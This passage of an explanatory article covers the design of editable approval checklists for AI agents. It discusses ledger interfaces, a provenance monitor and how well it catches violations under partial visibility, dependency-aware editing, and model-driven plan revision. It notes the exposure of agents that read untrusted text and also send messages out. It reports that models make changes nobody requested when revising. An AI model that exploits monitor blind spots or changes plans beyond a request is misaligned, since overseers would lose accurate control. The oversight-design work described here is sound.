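The comparison between the log and the ledger is the most interesting because both contained the same facts. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe proposals with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for factors such as task type and workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. But the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have made no difference or even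 slightly increased them. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate proposals with the ledger (103 of 120, against 105 with the log), but that difference is uncertain too.

The study has other limitations. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media communities. They describe their analysis as exploratory and didn't preregister it, meaning they didn't publicly commit to it before seeing the data. Half of the proposals were unsafe, whereas someone approving a real agent's work may see no unsafe proposals for weeks and stop checking carefully.

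In 12-step workflows, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe proposals with the ledger, against 20 of 60 with the log. But the ledger didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such proposals with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

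Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe proposals. Careful review also took 33.2 seconds per prompt, so the shop owner would need nearly an hour to get through 103 separate prompts.

### How the ledger finds a consequence

In the user study, the researchers supplied correct statements. A real product would need software to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent's tools actually do, without relying on the agent's account. For every file, it keeps a set of sources. When the agent makes a new file $z'$ from inputs $z_1$ to $z_k$, the new file inherits all of their sources:

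$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \dots \cup L(z_k)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the set of sources behind $z$. The rule is deliberately cautious, so a summary counts as derived from a customer list even if the agent copied nothing from the list. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" when its record is incomplete.

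The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. Without its memory of earlier steps, it caught 16 of the 80 violations that depended on those steps, down from 69. In a separate test, the monitor blocked any action it classified as a violation or unknown. For one agent, this cut runs with an unsafe effect from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. The tests used two small open models and scripted attacks, and assumed that the monitor could see nearly everything the agent did. When it could see only part of the activity, it caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps.

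### Showing the combined effect of the list

Steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful together, both in the ledger of what an agent has already done and in a checklist of what it plans to do. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to save the refund list, which includes customers' home addresses, in the finance folder, and a later step gives an outside accountant access to that folder. The owner might readily approve either step alone, but together they give someone outside the shop access to the addresses.

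Model Context Protocol makes a similar point about tools. The risk of a tool for searching email depends on what else the agent can do. The project cites the programmer Simon Willison, who warned about agents that can read private data, read text from untrusted sources and send messages out. The refund agent can do all three, since it reads order records, reads strangers' requests and emails customers.

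The checklist therefore needs a statement of its combined effect, next to the approve button. Terraform again offers a simple model. In an example from HashiCorp, a preview that lists each planned change ends with "Plan: 4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy." For the shop's original plan, the statement might be:

> In total, $1,860 leaves the account. 31 customers each get one email from the shop and one from Stripe. Finance gets one message. 40 requests leave the inbox, 9 of them without a reply.

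The last sentence might catch the owner's eye even if "Archive the requests" didn't.

The statement has to change with every edit. If the owner removes step 4, the shop's emails should disappear from it, and if the owner limits the archiving to paid requests, the last sentence should change to "31 requests leave the inbox". Otherwise the owner would be approving one plan after reading the effects of another. Ordinary code can work out these totals immediately from the structured calls. Discovering that addresses will reach the accountant is harder, because the software has to trace data from one step to the next before any of them has run. Where the software can't tell, the statement should mark the effect as "unknown", a category the ledger's monitor also has.

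Hossain and colleagues warn that people could rely on a confident summary even when it is wrong, and they want a study that deliberately shows reviewers false summaries. In the meantime, they recommend linking every claim to its evidence. On a checklist, clicking "customers' addresses leave the shop" could highlight both the step that saves the list and the step that shares the folder, and the owner could remove either one.

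## What follows from removing, moving or retargeting a step

If the shop's owner unchecks step 3, the statement of combined effects can show that no money will leave the account. But the other five steps stay checked, so step 4 would still email 31 customers about refunds they never received.

The six steps in the checklist depend on one another, though they look like separate choices. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, notes that a flat list of functions such as "login", "buy_item" and "logout" doesn't show which has to come first. A graph shows this with lines between the steps. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave users the plan as a graph. Most checklists show only the list, so the software has to store the graph in the background.

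### Needs links and order links

A needs link joins two steps when the later one is useless, false or harmful unless the earlier one runs. The shop's plan has five:

- Step 2 needs step 1, because the agent can't check requests it hasn't read.
- Step 3 needs step 2, because refunds without a check could go to people the shop owes nothing.
- Step 4 needs step 3, because the email would otherwise be false.
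- Step 5 needs step 3, because finance would otherwise record $1,860 that the shop never paid.
- Step 6 needs step 3, because archiving would otherwise bury 31 unpaid requests.

An order link joins two steps that can each run alone but must run in a set order if both run. The plan has one, between steps 4 and 6. Step 4, the email step, has to come first because it reads customers' addresses from the open requests, and step 6 closes those requests by archiving them.

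Researchers in classical AI planning drew this distinction long before language models. Their programs search for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it runs, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, give the standard test for a valid plan. For actions $o_1$ to $o_n$, it can be written as:

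$$\text{pre}(o_k) \subseteq s_{k-1} \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad g \subseteq s_n$$

Here $\text{pre}(o_k)$ is the set of preconditions of the $k$-th action, $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_k$ is the state after the $k$-th action, and $g$ is the goal. Each action's preconditions must be true before it runs, and the goal must be true at the end.

The shop's plan looks like this in those terms:

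| Step | Must be true first | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Requests are open | Agent has the requests |
| 2. Check | Agent has the requests | 31 requests confirmed |
| 3. Refund | 31 requests confirmed | 31 refunds made |
| 4. Email | Refunds made, requests are open | Customers informed |
| 5. Post total | Refunds made | Finance informed |
| 6. Archive | Refunds made | Requests no longer open |

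The links follow from the table. Islam and colleagues list three reasons why one action may have to come before another. In a producer-consumer pair, the earlier action makes a fact true and the later one relies on it, as with the refund and the email. In a consumer-threat pair, the earlier action relies on a fact that the later one makes false, as with the email and the archiving. In a threat-producer pair, the earlier action makes a fact false, and the later one makes it true for a further step. For example, if the plan both emptied the finance folder and saved the refund list there for an accountant, it would have to empty the folder first. Producer-consumer pairs are needs links, and the other two kinds are order links.

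A partial-order plan records an ordering between steps only where there is a reason for it, and leaves the rest open. The numbered list on the screen shows one possible order for running the steps.

Checklists need a broader idea of a precondition than many planners use. An email tool can send a message saying the refunds have gone through even if they haven't, so someone has to list the completed refunds as a precondition for sending it.

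### How many versions of the list work

Six checkboxes allow $2^6 = 64$ combinations. If step 3 is unchecked, steps 4, 5 and 6 must be unchecked too, which leaves three coherent combinations: no steps, step 1 alone, or steps 1 and 2. If step 3 is checked, steps 1 and 2 must be checked too, and the owner can choose any combination of steps 4, 5 and 6, which gives $2^3 = 8$ more. So 11 of the 64 combinations are coherent.

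The full list has $6! = 720$ possible orders. Steps 1, 2 and 3 must come first, in that order. The last three steps have six possible orders, and step 4 precedes step 6 in half of them:

- 4, 5, 6
- 4, 6, 5
- 5, 4, 6

Only three of the 720 orders are valid, and they differ only in where the finance message falls. Islam and colleagues measure how freely steps can be reordered with a score called flex, the share of pairs of steps that can go in either order. Of the 15 pairs in the shop's plan, 13 have a fixed order, so its flex is 2/15, or about 13%.

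An owner who can both uncheck and drag these six steps can make 1,957 different lists, of which only 15 would work. Most random edits would therefore break the plan. Real edits aren't random, but the screen doesn't show the owner any of these dependencies between steps.

### Removing a step

Unchecking only step 3 does the most damage. The agent would send 31 false emails, report $1,860 in refunds that never happened, and archive the requests of everyone still waiting for money. Each of those tool calls would succeed, so the owner would see no error message.

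Unchecking step 4 should have no effect on the other steps. The owner might do this because Stripe already emails each customer. Step 6 can still run, since archiving doesn't rely on the emails. But if the software treats the order link between steps 4 and 6 as a needs link, it will remove step 6 too. The inbox will then keep 31 requests that the shop has already paid, and someone could pay them again. The mistake would also reduce the available checkbox combinations from 11 to nine.

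*A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, by Hanks and Weld, describes a way to tell these cases apart. Their program adapted old plans to new problems, so it had to remove parts of a plan without breaking the rest. It tagged every constraint with the reason for it. ESTABLISH marked an ordering between a step that made a fact true and a later step that needed it, and PROTECT marked an ordering that kept a third step from making that fact false in between.

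The tags determine what happens after a deletion. Deleting a step that another step relies on leaves the second step with an "open condition", a precondition that nothing in the plan satisfies. Removing the refund therefore leaves three open conditions, in steps 4, 5 and 6. Deleting the relying step also removes the link, so any ordering that protected the link is no longer needed. Removing the email therefore leaves no open conditions, and archiving then has to wait only for the refunds.

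Unlike a classical plan's goal, a checklist's goal can change when its owner removes a step. If "finance informed" is part of the goal, removing step 5 makes the plan invalid by the strict test. But an owner who unchecks the finance message presumably no longer wants it sent, so the software should drop that goal along with the step and warn only about unmet preconditions. Hanks and Weld's program similarly began by deleting any goal of the old plan that the new problem didn't include.

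### Moving a step

If the owner drags step 6 above step 4, the archiving closes the requests before the email step can read the addresses. The software could put step 6 back, or it could choose different values for the steps so that they no longer touch the same thing, as Hanks and Weld's program could also do to resolve a conflict. In the shop, the email step could take the addresses from the order records instead. The order link between the two steps would then disappear, and the owner could put them in either order.

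The owner might also move the finance message above the refunds, so that finance has time to object. With its current wording, the message would then report a payment that hasn't happened. If the owner rewords it to ask finance to review a proposed $1,860, it depends only on the check in step 2. It also gains an order link to step 3, because an objection is of little use after the money has been sent. An edit can therefore change links as well as break them, so the software has to work them out again whenever the owner rewords a step.

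### Changing a target or a value

Suppose the owner changes the card refunds to store credit. The email still tells customers that the shop has refunded their money, the finance message still reports $1,860 in refunds, and the statement of combined effects still has that sum leaving the account and Stripe emailing each customer. A checker that looks only for missing or misplaced steps would not catch these errors, because all six steps are still there in the same order.

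To prevent this, later steps should refer to the values in earlier steps instead of copying them. If step 5 takes the amount and the number of customers from step 3, changing the amount from $60 to $50 updates the reported total from $1,860 to $1,550 without a model. Code can't update the wording of the email this way, so a model has to redraft it, and the owner has to read the new version before approving the list.

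An old email can look fine after such a change, so the redraft shouldn't depend on the model noticing a problem. *EviGraph* (2026), a system of research agents, has a suitable rule for its own repairs. After a change, the agents must regenerate everything that depends on the changed item, "even when its old content appears plausible", and leave everything else alone.

A new value can also make the plan depend on something the agent had no reason to check earlier. Store credit might require each customer to have an account with the shop. The agent wouldn't have checked who has an account while planning card refunds, so the plan has no step for customers without one.

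In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) found this kind of gap in an experiment on updating plans. A model would correctly choose supplier A without reading about suppliers B and C, because A met the requirements. When a later change ruled A out, the dependency graph lacked the facts needed to choose a replacement. In a checklist, the software should mark such missing facts as unknown and have the agent look them up before the owner approves.

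### Responses to a breaking edit

When an edit breaks the list, the software has five possible responses, and each has a cost. Take the owner who unchecks the refunds.

The software can refuse the edit. This prevents the false emails, but it is wrong if the owner has already refunded all 31 customers by hand. Steps 4, 5 and 6 would then be correct as they stand, and running step 3 would refund everyone twice. An unchecked box doesn't show whether the owner means "don't refund them" or "I've already done it".

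Removing the dependent steps, as fal does, is quick and usually safe, but it also removes any dependent step the owner still wanted, such as the emails to customers who have already received their money. The software should list what it removed and record why. If the owner checks step 3 again, steps 4, 5 and 6 should come back, except for any that the owner had unchecked separately.

A warning leaves the decision to the owner. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (2016) takes this approach with RADAR, which helps people plan by offering suggestions and alerts without enforcing them. One reason is that the person may be held responsible for the plan and its results. *Herding the Crowd* (2013), on planning by groups of online workers, adds that the software has incomplete information about what each action requires, so its warnings may be wrong and should not be binding. Still,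 a user in a hurry can dismiss a correct warning, in which case the 31 false emails go out.

The software can also ask the owner what will make "refunds made" true in place of step 3. The owner could answer that the refunds have already been made, choose store credit, or say that nothing will. This is the only response that settles what the owner meant, but it adds a question to every breaking edit, and the owner may not know the answer.

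Finally, the model can replan. This suits edits that leave a large gap, but the model may alter steps the owner didn't edit, so the owner has to reread the list. The model may also restore the removed step. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) shows how to prevent that in a classical planner. When a user asks why a plan includes an action, the method adds a goal that the action would violate. Any plan containing the action is then invalid, so the planner has to find one without it, and the user can compare the two plans.

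The right choice depends mostly on how sure the software is and how bad a mistake would be. It makes sense to refuse a list that can't run at all, such as one with two steps that each need the other. If a step would do something false or harmful, as with the emails, the software should ask the user. If the dependent steps only read or calculate, it can remove them and say so.

### An algorithm for checking edits

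The software can check an edited list with ordinary code. For each step, it keeps the tool calls, the facts the step needs, the step that supplies each fact, the order links, and the values the step takes from earlier ones. After each edit, it does the following:

1. Lock every step that has already run.
2. Apply the edit to a copy of the list.
3. Mark a step as broken if it needs a fact that isn't already true and that no earlier step supplies.
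4. Treat the broken steps as missing, and repeat the previous check until it marks nothing new.
5. For every order link whose two steps are both still in the list, check that they are in the right order.
6. For every changed value, update the later values that come from it and mark any free text that relies on it as out of date. Continue through the steps that use those values in turn.
7. Check the new tool calls for missing fields, wrong types and values over a limit.
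8. Show the user every knock-on change with its reason, along with the new combined effect, and keep the approve button disabled until the user has dealt with each one.

If the owner unchecks step 2, the first pass marks step 3, because nothing confirms the 31 requests. The second pass marks steps 4, 5 and 6, because nothing makes the refunds. The third pass finds nothing new. The owner might then see this:

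> You removed "Check them against the orders". Step 3 would refund 31 customers without that check. Steps 4, 5 and 6 need those refunds.
>
> (Put step 2 back) (Remove steps 3 to 6 too) (I have already checked the orders)

The repetition matters because checking only one link ahead would remove the refunds but leave the emails about them. When Retinraj limited the software to direct dependents, only 9.2% of the updated plans were fully correct.

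The rule about locked steps applies when users can edit during a run. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) sets similar limits on a model that revises a running plan. Finished steps are permanent, and the model has to add a new step to retry one that failed. It also can't create circular dependencies or refer to a step that doesn't exist. In the shop, an owner who unchecks step 3 after the refunds have gone out should be told that unchecking it won't bring the money back.

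Retinraj's software took about 20 to 24 milliseconds to find a chain of seven affected decisions in a graph of 10,000 items, which is fast enough that a six-step checklist could run the whole check after every click.

*Atomic Task Graph* (2026) goes further and simulates the plan before a run, to look for missing steps, wrong assumptions about dependencies and outputs that don't fit the next step's inputs. The simulation might catch the missing customer accounts in the store credit example. The eight-step check would find them only if someone had already listed an account as a requirement for store credit.

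### Where the links come from

The algorithm's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its links. The most reliable links come from declared inputs and outputs. In the Model Context Protocol's shopping cart example, one tool creates a basket and returns its ID, and the tool that adds an item requires that ID. Software can therefore detect that the second call depends on the first. It could detect the link between steps 3 and 4 just as easily if the shop's email tool required a refund ID.

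But an ordinary email tool takes only an address and some text. The protocol's format for describing a tool has fields for inputs, outputs and general behavior, but none for conditions that must be true before the call. A provider can put those conditions in the written description, but software can't reliably use them there.

Tools can depend on each other in ways their inputs and outputs don't show. For example, some tools work only after the agent has logged in, while others send a message or create a transaction, which changes the state of the world but returns nothing useful to a later step. In *HyperAgent*, Zhai, Tan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o extract such conditions and effects from the documentation and score the possible links, then had experts confirm or reject them. They consider it unreliable to have a model infer whole chains of tools from descriptions alone.

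Software can also learn links from records of past runs. *ToolSpace* (2026) finds a state dependency when one call changes an object and the next call reads or changes it. It doesn't count two calls that only contain the same value. This is sensible because the number 60 could be a price in one step and a quantity in another.

The last source is a model's guess. For *ParaAgent* (2026), three models voted on possible links among 50,011 tools, and a fourth broke ties. They accepted 147,503 links. Of these, 43,087 were "hard", meaning one tool requires a value or state that the other produces. The other 104,416 were "soft", meaning one tool often comes before the other but doesn't have to. Software that treated every accepted link as a needs link would misclassify 71% of them. The soft links aren't order links either, because an order link is mandatory whenever both steps run.

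The model that writes the plan can also leave out a dependency between steps. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a planner that fails to make an analysis step wait for the file it needs. The graph still passes the system's checks for circular dependencies and unreachable steps, because it has neither.

### What a missing link costs

Retinraj measured the damage in 120 artificial workflows for purchasing, scheduling and allocating resources, with about 15 decisions each. Two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, made a plan and then listed the facts and earlier decisions that each decision relied on. Retinraj changed some of the facts four times, and after each change the model redid only the decisions that its list linked to the changed facts.

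Luna found 94.9% of the links and Sol found 82.4%, and almost none of the links they listed were false. But only 87.6% of Luna's updated plans and 73.3% of Sol's were fully correct. When the models redid every decision from scratch, 99.4% of Luna's plans and 100% of Sol's were fully correct. With a complete and correct set of links, the rates were 98.0% and 100%, so the models could repair a plan well when the links showed which parts to repair.

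On a subset of 30 workflows, Retinraj damaged the links on purpose:

| Links used | Fully correct plans, Luna | Decisions redone, Luna | Fully correct plans, Sol | Decisions redone, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model listed them | 88.3% | 5.9 | 70.8% | 5.4 |
| About 30% removed | 0.0% | 3.6 | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| False links added | 90.0% | 9.5 | 71.7% | 9.1 |
| Direct links only | 9.2% | 2.2 | 9.2% | 2.1 |

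Missing links ruined every plan, while false links mainly created extra work. Retinraj improved the results with a simple change, giving the models the names of all the available records, but not their contents, while they listed the links. With this change, Sol got every plan right on 60 new workflows, but Luna reached only 84.8%.

These were changes to facts, not edits by a user, and the workflows had explicit rules and one right answer. The scoring was also harsh, since one wrong decision made the whole plan count as wrong. But a changed value in a checklist affects other steps in the same way, and one false email to 31 customers would be a serious mistake even if everything else were correct.

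The results suggest that software should include doubtful links, as long as it uses them only to ask the owner a question. A false link wastes a few seconds of the owner's time if it triggers a warning, but it deletes something the owner wanted if the software removes steps automatically. So the software should remove steps automatically only when the links come from declared inputs and outputs or a person has confirmed them.

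### When the user removes a safeguard

Missing links are most dangerous around steps that exist only to prevent harm. Suppose the shop asks its agent to clear out old orders, and the plan has two steps:

1. Copy the orders from before 2020 to a backup drive.
2. Delete them from the order system.

The backup step reads the orders and the deletion step destroys them, but the deletion doesn't use the backup. An analysis based on what the tools do therefore finds a consumer-threat pair, which is an order link. If the owner then unchecked the backup, the software would keep the deletion without a warning, just as it correctly keeps the archiving when the owner unchecks the emails.

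Other methods also miss the link between a backup and the later step that makes it necessary. *ToolSpace*'s definition requires the first call to change an object that the second one touches, and making a copy doesn't change the original. Hanks and Weld's program removes a step once it no longer supplies a fact to any other step. The backup supplies no such fact, so a program that tidied the list by this rule might delete it without being asked.

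The check in step 2 of the refund plan has the same weakness. The agent already has the 31 names from its draft, so the refund calls have all the inputs they need without another check, and a comparison of inputs and outputs shows nothing missing. But an employee may have refunded one of those customers by hand since the agent drafted the plan.

The remedy is to write the safeguard as a precondition of the dangerous action. If the delete tool requires "a current backup exists", removing the backup step leaves an open condition on the deletion, which the algorithm detects. The designer or the tool's provider should write this condition once, by hand, because a model that has to add it to every plan will sometimes omit it. This would take little work, since most organizations have few tools that delete records or pay out money.

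A step's condition should state the fact it requires, such as "a backup exists", rather than the earlier step that would make it true. An owner who made a backup last night can then confirm that it exists and uncheck the agent's backup step. If there is no backup, the line for the deletion should change to something like "Delete 4,000 orders with no backup. You can't undo this."

Users may not know why a safeguard is there. In an example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a commander using RADAR asks for an explanation of a plan. The system's explanation is that deploying big fire engines or rescuers requires alerting the fire chief first, a rule missing from its model of what the commander knew. On a checklist, a user in a hurry could easily mistake "Alert the fire chief" for a courtesy and skip it. A short reason next to the step, such as "required before sending fire engines",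 would make that mistake less likely.

Checkpoints are also safeguards, and users can bypass one without unchecking it. If the pause before the refunds is a separate row between steps 2 and 3, the owner can drag step 3 above it, and the money goes out before the run stops. The software should attach the pause to the refund step so they move together. If the owner splits the refunds into two batches, both should keep the pause.

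## Asking the model to revise the plan

Some edits need more rewriting than ordinary code can do. The switch from card refunds to store credit, for example, affects several later steps. The shop's owner could revise those steps by hand, or type "Give store credit instead of refunds" and let the model rewrite the plan.

Typing a one-sentence request is less work than editing the checklist by hand, and the model may fix problems the owner hadn't realized the change would cause elsewhere in the plan. But, as with any replanning, the model may also change things the owner wanted to keep.

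### Changes the user didn't ask for

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much 19 models damaged real documents from 52 professional fields while editing them. Each model had to make an edit and then reverse it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again, so a perfect model would return the original. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models of the time had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors. After two edits, the damage was between 3% and 6%.

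A six-step plan is far shorter than those documents, and stronger models have come out since, so these rates probably overstate the risk for a checklist. Still, errors can build up the same way if the owner asks for repeated revisions.

A model asked for a narrow revision may change more than the user requested. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to make only grammar edits to essays still significantly changed the meaning. In a checklist, this matters most for free-text steps, because their wording is the agent's instruction.

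Models can also fail to make the requested change. *Seq@K* (2026) found that 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts at coding tasks were identical to the previous attempt, though two other models never resubmitted the same answer. In another task, a model revised its answer several times, changed parts that the feedback hadn't questioned, and failed on the same point every time. The owner therefore has to check that the model made the requested change and no others.

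### Cocoa

Cocoa is a document editor in which scientific researchers plan work with an agent (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026). The user highlights a question in their notes and picks one of several plans the agent proposes. The plan appears as a bulleted list, which the user can edit like any other text.

Each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or to the user. A researcher might let the agent search for papers but choose the most important ones personally. When the run reaches a step assigned to the user, it pauses until the user has done the work.

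Cocoa also checks whether an edit has made the plan incoherent. For example, one step might produce a set of papers and the next might look for similar ones. If the user changes the first step to produce a list of authors, the next step no longer makes sense, so Cocoa removes the later steps and writes new ones to complete the plan. The user can also ask for alternatives to a single step.

Asking the model to revise the plan saves the user from fixing every later step by hand, but one edit can replace half the plan. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps because their results could still be useful. Feng and colleagues suggest letting users keep several branches of a plan and swap steps in and out.

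Sixteen researchers tested Cocoa in late 2024. Each worked on two open tasks from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with a chatbot that used the same agent. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chatbot, a statistically significant difference. Nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chatbot on this question. Ease of use was rated 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for the chatbot, and usefulness 3.5 for both. Neither comparison showed a significant difference, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest one.

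Participants completed 86 steps with Cocoa. They edited 28, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4. Cocoa triggered 14 rewrites of later steps. Most participants gave every step to the agent, partly because they had little time. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on real projects, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading closely and developing arguments.

The chatbot had no editable plan, so the study can't show how much the automatic rewrites helped. The better steering could have come from editing steps by hand, running them one at a time or correcting the agent's results along the way.

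### AMBIPOM's three choices

He and colleagues compared ways of revising a plan more directly. In their prototype, AMBIPOM, a planner model divides a question among four agents that specialize in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. The user has three choices to make about each revision:

- Edit directly or use words. Ordinary code applies a direct edit exactly as the user made it, while a comment goes to the model, which rewrites the plan.
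- Revise the whole plan or a selected part.
- Make a small edit, such as deleting a step, or a compound one, such as merging two steps or splitting one. The model can work out the details of a merge or split.

A comment on the whole plan and a comment on part of it lead to different kinds of rewrite:

$$P'_{\text{whole}} = \text{planner}(P, f), \qquad P'_{\text{part}} = \text{planner}(S, f) \oplus (P \setminus S)$$

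Here $P$ is the old plan, $f$ is the user's comment, $S$ is the selected part, $P \setminus S$ is everything else, and $\oplus$ means putting the two back together. In a partial rewrite, the model changes only the steps in $S$. It sees only those steps and the inputs and outputs that connect them to the rest of the plan, and it must keep those connections unchanged. He and colleagues left out the rest of the plan because extra context could make the model break the required format more often.

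### How 13 people revised plans

He and colleagues recruited 13 people from one industry research lab, nearly all of them experienced with language models. Each person answered eight questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. Each question came with a plan, and participants had to fix any errors in it. They had all of AMBIPOM's controls for four of the questions, but for the other four they could only comment on the whole plan and make small direct edits.

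Participants did slightly better with the basic controls, getting 37 of 52 answers right, against 33 of 52 with the full set. Their plans also scored slightly higher, at 2.90 out of 3 against 2.81. With so few people, these differences could easily be chance, but they are no evidence that the extra controls improved the plans.

With the basic controls, participants found comments less demanding than direct edits, which is why people might still prefer them. But they said the results matched their intentions less well (5.6 out of 7, against 6.4 for direct edits). One participant compared a request to rewrite the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would ruin the plan. Yet nobody chose editing by hand as their favorite method overall. People typically used a comment for a large change and then corrected the details themselves.

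People also usually told the model exactly what to do. Of 178 comments, 169 gave an instruction such as "split this node", and only nine described a problem and left the model to solve it. In this group, comments mostly saved people the work of making changes they had already decided on.

Ten of the 13 participants reviewed the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. That works for a task like counting chapters, but the shop's owner can't send 31 refunds to test the plan.

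Early in the sessions, people recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results, but as they got tired, they accepted answers that looked plausible. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, much longer than most people would spend on one checklist. But if every comment produces a new plan to read, users may not have enough attention left to check each one.

### How a model revised 1,150 broken plans

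For a larger test, He and colleagues made 1,150 broken versions of 200 correct plans by removing a step, changing a step's description, assigning a step to the wrong agent, or splitting or merging steps. They then gave the planner, GPT-4o, an instruction describing the repair. Because they had the original plans, they could check whether the model restored the right structure and left the other steps alone.

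For 250 of the broken plans, all based on arithmetic problems, they also ran the repaired plan and checked its final answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for each kind of repair:

| How the model revised the plan | Add a step | Change a description | Change the agent | Merge consecutive steps | Merge parallel steps | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
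| Rewrote the selected part | 12.8% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.7% | 2.0% | 54.5% |
| Rewrote the selected part, with the whole plan visible | 37.8% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.7% |
| Issued a sequence of edits | 26.8% | 90.7% | 86.0% | 37.0% | 16.7% | 55.3% |

In the last row, the model wrote a list of operations, such as adding a step or changing a link, and software applied them one by one. The 55.3% is generous because it leaves out the 53 of 250 sequences that contained an operation the software couldn't apply. If those count as failures, the model got 109 of 250 right, or 43.6%.

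The narrower methods did well when the repair concerned one step. They did badly when it changed how steps connect.

A sequence of edits can go wrong because each operation has to fit the plan as the earlier ones left it. To handle customers without accounts, the model might have to insert a step that checks for accounts, link it to the store credit, add a second email and send it only to the right people. If the model links the check to the wrong step, every later operation builds on that mistake.

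A partial rewrite can fail because the fix may require changes outside the selected part. If the owner selects only step 3 and asks for store credit, the model can't correct the email in step 4. Giving the model the whole plan as context raised its score for adding a step from 12.8% to 37.8%, but it still couldn't change anything outside the selection.

He and colleagues also tried letting the model change the connections around the selected part. The rewritten part then fitted back into the plan more often, but the share of correct answers fell to 18.7%, or to 50.6% when the model could see the whole plan. The model used this freedom to make changes that the repair didn't need.

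Rewriting the whole plan was less disruptive than the participant's remark about dice suggests. Between 97.3% and 100% of the other steps stayed the same, depending on the kind of repair, and 98.1% did when the instruction was to change one description. At that rate, a rewrite of the shop's six-step plan would contain an unrequested change at most about one time in ten. The owner may stop looking for changes that rare, even though they would happen often enough to cause trouble.

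GPT-4o was an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may handle all four methods better. The test was also easier than real use, because each plan had one known fault and the instruction described the repair. In a smaller test, the researchers used 51 faulty plans that an even older model had written by itself, with GPT-5.4 standing in for the user. Rewriting the whole plan led to a correct answer for 20 of them, while rewriting a selected part did so for only one. Here the simulated user also had to choose the right part, and the faults were often spread across the plan.

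### How much of the old plan to keep

Research on classical planning calls leaving the rest of a plan alone "plan stability". Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared replanning from scratch with adapting the old plan in *Plan stability*. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that in one set of their runs, adapting the plan changed 8.9% of its first actions, while replanning changed 66.0%.

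Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, argue that stability matters when people have already put considerable effort into checking a plan. They measure the distance between an old plan $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$ by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

$$D(\pi, \pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|$$

If the shop's new plan has a different step 3 and a different email, the distance is 4, because two actions were dropped and two were added. Their method finds the valid plan with the smallest distance from the original, counting zero for each action it reuses and one for each action it drops or adds. In one group of test problems, these plans differed from the originals by 5.7 actions on average, compared with 30 for plans made from scratch.

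The method needs a formal description of every action, which most tools don't have. The measure also ignores order. If a model moved the archiving step above the emails, the distance would be zero, even though the emails would then fail.

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compares ways of revising travel itineraries after cancellations and closures. Full replanning had the highest success rate when several things went wrong together. After a single problem, a repair method did nearly as well and kept much more of the itinerary the traveler had accepted.

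Tewari turns this trade-off into a formula. Repairing the old plan is better than replacing it when

$$\Delta + c_R - c_P < \sigma (D_P - D_R)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much worse the repaired plan is than a fresh one, $c_R$ and $c_P$ are the costs of repairing and replanning, $D_R$ and $D_P$ are the amounts of change each would cause, and $\sigma$ is the burden each change puts on people who rely on the old plan. Tewari developed the formula for plans that break during a run, but it also fits a plan that the user has read and not yet approved. In that case, $\sigma$ is mostly the effort of rereading a changed line. As models reduce $c_P$, avoiding that effort becomes the main reason to keep the old plan.

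Tewari also estimates how far a change will spread. In a plan of $n$ steps, changing one randomly chosen step means rechecking $1 + R/n$ steps on average, where $R$ is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The shop's six-step plan has 12 such pairs, so a change affects three steps on average. The number varies from only one step for a change to the finance message to as many as all six for a change to step 1.

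A partial rewrite therefore suits the finance message. If the refunds change, the model should be allowed to revise the whole plan, or at least every step that depends on the refunds. The owner then needs an easy way to see what the model changed.

### Showing the difference and asking again

AMBIPOM lists the steps a rewrite has added or removed, but one participant still asked for a "visual difference". He et al. recommend showing users how a revision would change the plan before applying it.

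*Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the user asks the model to revise the plan, the system shows the current and proposed plans side by side, with a short summary of the differences. The proposal doesn't replace the current plan until the user approves it. A status bar shows whether the plan is a draft, a proposal or locked for execution, and a timeline keeps the earlier versions.

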